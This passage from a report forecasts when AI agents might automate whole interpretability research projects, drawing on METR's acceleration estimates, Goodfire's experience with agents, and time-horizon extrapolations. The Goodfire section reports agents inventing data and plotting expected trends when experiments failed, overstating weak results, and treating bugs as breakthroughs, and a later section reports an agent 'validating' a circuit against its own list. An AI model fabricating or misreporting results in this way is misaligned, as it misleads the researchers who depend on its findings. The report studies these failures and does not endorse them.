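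METR also examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's overall progress. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They used Anthropic's version of the ECI to measure how quickly its models were improving on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5–2.8).

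METR's estimate of the acceleration depends on which models it includes. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With models from all developers, METR got 1.4, and other choices in the analysis gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. At 1.9, this would mean that AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. METR had no controlled comparison, so it could not cleanly separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes, such as more computing power.

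Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore cannot check how METR weighed it. Anthropic's private estimate was similar, however. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central figure for the speed-up was just under 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

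The index measures how well models do on clear tasks, so a figure of 1.9, even if accurate, would not mean that interpretability projects at Anthropic finish in half the time. A better explanation of a circuit, for example, would not raise the index. Faster progress could still let agents do more interpretability work sooner, if it extends to the judgment that work requires.

### Interpretability experiments at Goodfire

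Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes its own experience with agents in *You and Your Research Agent*. It mentions GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so it probably dates from the second half of 2025, and the agents it describes were much weaker than those in OpenAI's October data. It gives examples but no success rates, though it is a rare description of agents doing interpretability as part of a team's daily work.

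In one trial, Goodfire gave its agent, Scribe, a DNA model called Evo 2, an SAE and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked it to find interesting features. Scribe found one that was active on the genes for ribosomal RNA, part of the cell's machinery for making proteins. Researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported this feature in a paper on Evo 2. That paper may have been in Scribe's training data, but Scribe still had to run the model and produce the evidence. In other trials, it located neurons that let GPT-2 produce the digits of pi, and steered an image generator by adding the difference between its activations for smiling and frowning faces.

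An agent's broad knowledge helped with this kind of work. For example, Evo 2 behaves differently when it reads the DNA sequences TAA, TAG and TGA. An agent recognizes these as the signals that tell a cell to stop building a protein, which a machine learning specialist might not. Goodfire also found that agents often proposed good follow-up experiments after an initial result.

The most useful tool was a notebook, a document in which an agent can run code one piece at a time while the model being studied stays in memory. A trivial error in an ordinary script can mean starting over after several minutes of loading, whereas in a notebook the agent can correct one piece and continue. Goodfire also found that notebooks made the work easier to review because they kept the code, results and explanation together. Better tools produce gains like these without requiring a more capable model.

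Most of Scribe's failures involved too little skepticism about results. When a bug or a blocked download stopped an experiment, an agent sometimes invented data and plotted the trend it expected. Agents described weak results as "meaningful signal", or emphasized the one input in a hundred that worked. They also mistook errors for breakthroughs, such as a perfect score caused by a bug in their own code. Goodfire expected many of these problems to fade as models improved, and in the meantime used a second agent to criticize the first one's work. A year later, the agents in Epoch's test still played down their repeated runs.

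Goodfire attributes the difference between research and software mainly to the lack of a quick way to check research results. Without one, an agent running experiments cannot easily tell when to stop and accept that an effect is absent. The agent also lacks much of the context, because a research team's knowledge of what it has already tried may exist only in old messages and people's memories, whereas existing code usually contains most of what a programmer needs to add a feature. Agents also have far more software than research experiments to learn from, and their developers have mostly tested them on software.

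In other ways, experiments suit agents better than software development does. Ten agents adding the same feature to a program would get in each other's way, but ten agents investigating the same question may try different approaches, and one useful result can justify the whole effort. Goodfire also treats agreement between the agents as a form of replication. This is weaker evidence than agreement between independent researchers, because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. Anthropic's auditing agents probably did this when they stuck to their first ideas.

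Bad experiments also do less damage than bad code when left unreviewed. A team that accepts code it doesn't understand may be unable to change its software later, but it can leave a questionable experiment unread and carry on with related work. Someone still has to check the experiment before relying on it, and Goodfire found that this checking was the main limit on how many experiments its agents could usefully run.

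## Forecasts for whole research projects

Checking results may continue to limit how many experiments a team can use, but agents keep taking on longer tasks. If their time horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, we can calculate when it will reach the length of a whole project.

### Extrapolating the horizon

If the horizon is *H* on the day of measurement and doubles every *D* months, then after *t* months it is *H* × 2^(*t*/*D*). Setting this equal to *L*, the length of the project in human working time, gives

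*t* = *D* × log₂(*L*/*H*)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. A project of 160 hours, or four weeks of full-time work, is a third as long as the smallest full investigation considered earlier. Reaching that length from METR's May 2026 measurement of at least 16 hours would take 3.3 doublings. That is 12 months at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, or 23 months at the long-run doubling time of 7 months, which METR (2026) found for models going back to GPT-2.

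OpenAI's field data imply a longer wait. If a tenth of the delegated tasks were impossible, the horizon in October was about 3 hours. It would have to double 5.7 times from there to cover the same project, which would take 21 months at the faster rate and 40 months at the slower one.

Each wait starts on the date of the measurement. The 12 months began in May 2026, so counting them from December would give a date seven months too late. The table gives the resulting dates for a 160-hour project, with two more starting points for 80% success.

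| Starting horizon | Success rate | Date of measurement | Reaches 160 h if *D* = 3.6 | Reaches 160 h if *D* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 h, METR's tasks | 50% | May 2026 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| 40 h, METR's tasks | 50% | November 2026 | June 2027 | January 2028 |
| 3 h, OpenAI's field data | 50% | October 2026 | July 2028 | February 2030 |
| 4 h, METR's tasks | 80% | November 2026 | June 2028 | December 2029 |
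| 26 min, OpenAI's field data | 80% | October 2026 | May 2029 | October 2031 |

The update from 16 to 40 hours barely changed the earlier date, but it narrowed the range from 11 months to 7 because fewer doublings remain. All the horizons and doubling times come from software and general AI research, so none of these dates is a forecast for interpretability.

### Which input matters most

A given percentage error changes the forecast most when it is in the doubling time, *D*. For the 21-month wait calculated from the field horizon, a 10% error in *D* changes the answer by two months, while a 10% error in *H* changes it by about two weeks. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different treatments of the human times, so that source of error is small.

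But the plausible range for *H* is far wider than 10%. Choosing 3 hours instead of 40 adds 13 months if the doubling time *D* is 3.6 months, and 26 if it is 7. Choosing a *D* of 7 months instead of 3.6 adds 7 months if *H* is 40 hours, and 20 if it is 3. The doubling time is therefore the main question for people who trust the field data, while for people who trust METR's tasks, it matters more whether those tasks resemble the work.

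The forecast date depends only modestly on the length of the project. The forecast for a 480-hour study is 6 months later than for a 160-hour one at the faster rate and 11 months later at the slower rate. For a 2,000-hour study, it is 13 or 26 months later than for the 160-hour one.

The wait for 80% success depends on the slope of METR's success curve. The 80% horizon is *H*(1/4)^(1/*β*), so getting from 50% to 80% on the same project takes

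2/*β* extra doublings

That is 3.3 doublings with a slope of 0.6, or 12 months at the faster rate, and 2.5 doublings with a slope of 0.8, or 9 months. METR (2026) found that reasonable alternative curves can double the estimated 80% horizons of recent models, which would make the date one doubling time earlier.

The field data are too limited for a confident forecast of the 80% horizon. The unadjusted 80% horizon hardly moved between March and October, and at that pace it would take well over a decade to reach 160 hours. Treating a tenth of the tasks in both months as impossible shortens that to less than seven years. The last row of the table is little more than an illustration, because this one small assumption changes the forecast so much.

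### Whether the doubling time will hold

METR fitted an exponential because it matched the data for models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR says it has seen no sign of the growth slowing.

Since then, the growth has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early results and compared how well they predicted later ones. It found strong evidence of acceleration in METR's horizon, Epoch's general capability index and an index of mathematics tests. Two separate trends fitted best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep accelerating did about as well, though, so the growth rate remains uncertain.

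Small changes in the doubling time make a large difference to the forecast. Starting from a 3-hour horizon and a first doubling of 3.6 months, the wait for a 160-hour project falls from 21 months to 16 if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and rises to 26 if each takes 10% more. If doubling times keep shrinking at that rate, the horizon would pass every finite length within three years. This is conceivable because an AI that could do any task a person can do would have no finite horizon.

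A slowdown is also plausible. The faster growth coincided with heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and is rewarded for the ones that work. Developers may not be able to keep expanding its use at the same rate. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months for one more year and every 7 months after that, the wait from a 3-hour horizon would be 29 months, ending in March 2029.

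### Published forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects automated research earlier than the field data in the table suggest. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group member with the shortest timelines, had given only a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

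They changed their minds mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic, which they read as showing that AI had made progress there 1.7 times as fast. They then extrapolated in several ways.

| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Trend in research taste (skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
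| Rising productivity gain per point of Epoch's capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

These forecasts share much of their evidence, so they agree more closely than independent ones would. The first takes METR's estimate as given, and the fourth uses measurements in which Claude judged its own contribution. Lifland and colleagues say that staff may overstate their gains. METR reported that much of the evidence behind its assessment had several plausible interpretations. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation to near-full automation by the end of 2027, which Mowshowitz quotes, also uses Anthropic's automation data.

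The forecasters' model also did badly on its latest test. As of August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Lifland and colleagues accept that the model was wrong but have no firm conclusions about why. Keeping only the runs that match the new estimate doesn't fix whatever caused the error.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the evidence from Anthropic as a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect an explosive feedback loop afterwards. Davidson argues that AI labor has already roughly doubled the pace of AI research without running short of computing power for experiments. This rules out compute being a tight limit already, but it could still become one later.

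METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that a METR researcher has published a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model that forecasts near-full automation of AI research. Because the simplified version is derived from the original, agreement between the two would be weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the company has an internal goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that it may miss this goal. A goal is weaker evidence than a forecast, since companies often set ambitious goals to direct effort, but it indicates that OpenAI considers the date possible.

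*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers others who revised their timelines after METR's report. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicts very rapid progress very soon, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz notes that many others are skeptical.

For interpretability, the forecasts' definitions matter as much as their dates. A company that preferred AI to all its human researchers would presumably have automated its interpretability team too. But most of the trends in the table measure how quickly models and AI companies improve, and both could keep improving for some time while interpretability lags behind.

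### How earlier forecasts did

In January 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about 5 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours to allow for a possible acceleration. About five weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. In March, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

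The reported figure of about 40 hours in November is well above Cotra's first median and well below the revised guess. Growth from Claude Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes in December 2025 to that figure implies a doubling every 3.8 months, while reaching 100 hours by the end of 2026 would have required a doubling every 2.9 months. Cotra had also doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure such horizons, so the true value may be higher. The two forecasts show how much a single new measurement can change an experienced forecaster's estimate.

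METR's original estimate was also too slow. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) extrapolated the trend and predicted a one-month horizon (167 working hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Extrapolating from the 40-hour measurement now gives early 2028, even with the slower doubling time.

Other forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario made detailed predictions for 2025 to 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. Yet the acceleration that METR's report implies is five months ahead of the same scenario. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within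 three months. A forecast for whole interpretability projects should have an error range of at least a year or two in each direction.

### Why interpretability might come early

Some features of interpretability should make it easier to automate than most sciences. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan calls it a "dream problem" for research agents. The experiments need only a model and some computing power, and researchers have already built many of the tools. An agent that thinks an attention head copies names can disable the head and check whether the model still copies them, while a biologist with a similar idea about a gene may have to wait weeks for cells to grow.

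Many of the experiments are also cheap. Karvonen and colleagues' agents tested explanations of a behavior for a dollar or two, whereas Epoch AI gave each agent 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method. If compute eventually limits automated AI research, as Davidson thinks it might, interpretability research on small models should slow down less than most AI research. This advantage would not extend to work on the largest models or to studies that train their own models, as Harrasse and colleagues did.

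Developers could also turn part of interpretability into a verifiable task. Suppose one agent invents a method for analyzing a model. A second agent then predicts something about the model's behavior, such as which extra training examples would improve it most, once with the method and once without. The method's score is the improvement in accuracy or the reduction in compute. The experimenters can find the right answers by brute force, which is slow but needs no expert opinion, and can test the method on kinds of prediction its inventor never saw. Interpretability would then be much more like the research engineering problems on which agents already do well.

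Karvonen and colleagues' experiment came close to this design, and none of the tools they tested improved the predictions. Agents could use a working score to look for better tools, but nobody has yet shown that they would find any. A method might also score well by predicting behavior without explaining it. Brute force cannot answer some of the most important questions, such as whether a model is pursuing a goal over a longer period than any test covers.

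### Why it might come late

Researchers do not agree on what makes an explanation good. Tan reports that even human reviewers disagree about what it means for a finding to generalize. The finding might have to hold on other tasks or in other models, or only the general idea might have to carry over. Tan's group, which built MechEvalAgent, also does not know how to evaluate that agent.

Without an agreed standard, an agent can follow the steps of research without learning anything. In one of Tan's examples, a research agent "validated" the components of a circuit by checking whether they appeared in the list it had started with. A programmer who made a similar mistake would probably find out when the program failed.

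This also makes agents harder to train. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers, but is hard to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. It found none on a fourth, which uses unusual machine learning problems and allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their training on such conditions. However, it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

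Interpretability may have missed much of the acceleration for the same reason. Agents also have few complete studies to learn from, and those studies rarely record failed ideas. If interpretability did miss much of the acceleration, 7 months would be a better estimate of the doubling time than 3.6 months, and the field horizon would reach a 160-hour project in 2030 instead of 2028.

The case for early automation is convincing for running experiments and for testing claims that an intervention could refute. For whole projects, the case for later automation currently seems stronger. An intervention can show that a component matters, but someone still has to decide whether the explanation is specific enough and whether the question was worth asking. The field rows of the table are therefore a better starting point for forecasting whole interpretability projects than METR's 40 hours. A good automatic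 score for explanations would be a strong reason to forecast earlier dates.

### Joining short tasks into a project

Agents might not need a 160-hour horizon to complete a 160-hour project if someone could divide it into tasks they can already do. Cotra argues that work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. People can build different parts of a month-long software project at the same time, but they can hardly share the debugging of one failing test. In the extreme case, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might complete projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra expects this to work only partly, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself be a two-month task.

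Errors also compound over a project. If a project has ten independent steps and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, it gets all ten right about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). To finish 80% of such projects, the agent would have to get each step right about 98% of the time.

Checking between steps can change this a great deal. Suppose a check catches a fraction *c* of the failed steps and never rejects a good one, and the agent then tries again once, succeeding with probability *r*. A step that succeeds at first with probability *p* now ends well with probability

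*p* + (1 − *p*) × *c* × *r*

| Failures the check catches | Success rate of the retry | Each step | All ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% | 35% |
| Half | 90% | 94.5% | 57% |
| 80% | 30% | 92.4% | 45% |
| 80% | 90% | 97.2% | 75% |
| All | 90% | 99% | 90% |

The row with a 30% retry rate may be the most realistic of the middle three, because Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's repeated attempts at a task usually have the same outcome. Telling the agent what went wrong, or giving the step to a different model, might help more than rerunning the step.

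Agents already do better on long tasks than they would if they had a constant chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of work. At that constant risk, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would complete only 6% of 160-hour tasks, whereas METR's curve, with a slope of 0.6, predicts 30%. The agent's 80% horizon would also be about a third of its 50% horizon, but METR estimates less than a fifth for GPT-5 and about a tenth for Opus 4.6. Agents probably notice and repair some of their mistakes, and some long tasks contain nothing that a given agent finds hard. The 30% is still an extrapolation far beyond METR's longest version 1.1 tasks.

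Some steps in an interpretability project are much easier to check than others. An agent can test whether its code runs, whether a circuit reproduces the model's behavior, and whether disabling a component has the predicted effect. It has no comparable test for its choice of question or its final interpretation. Suppose a project has ten steps, and the agent has a 90% chance of getting each one right on a single attempt. Suppose also that it has a perfect check and one independent retry for every step except those two. The eight checked steps would all succeed 92% of the time, but the whole project would succeed only 75% of the time. If a person made the other two decisions correctly, the project's success rate would rise to 92%.
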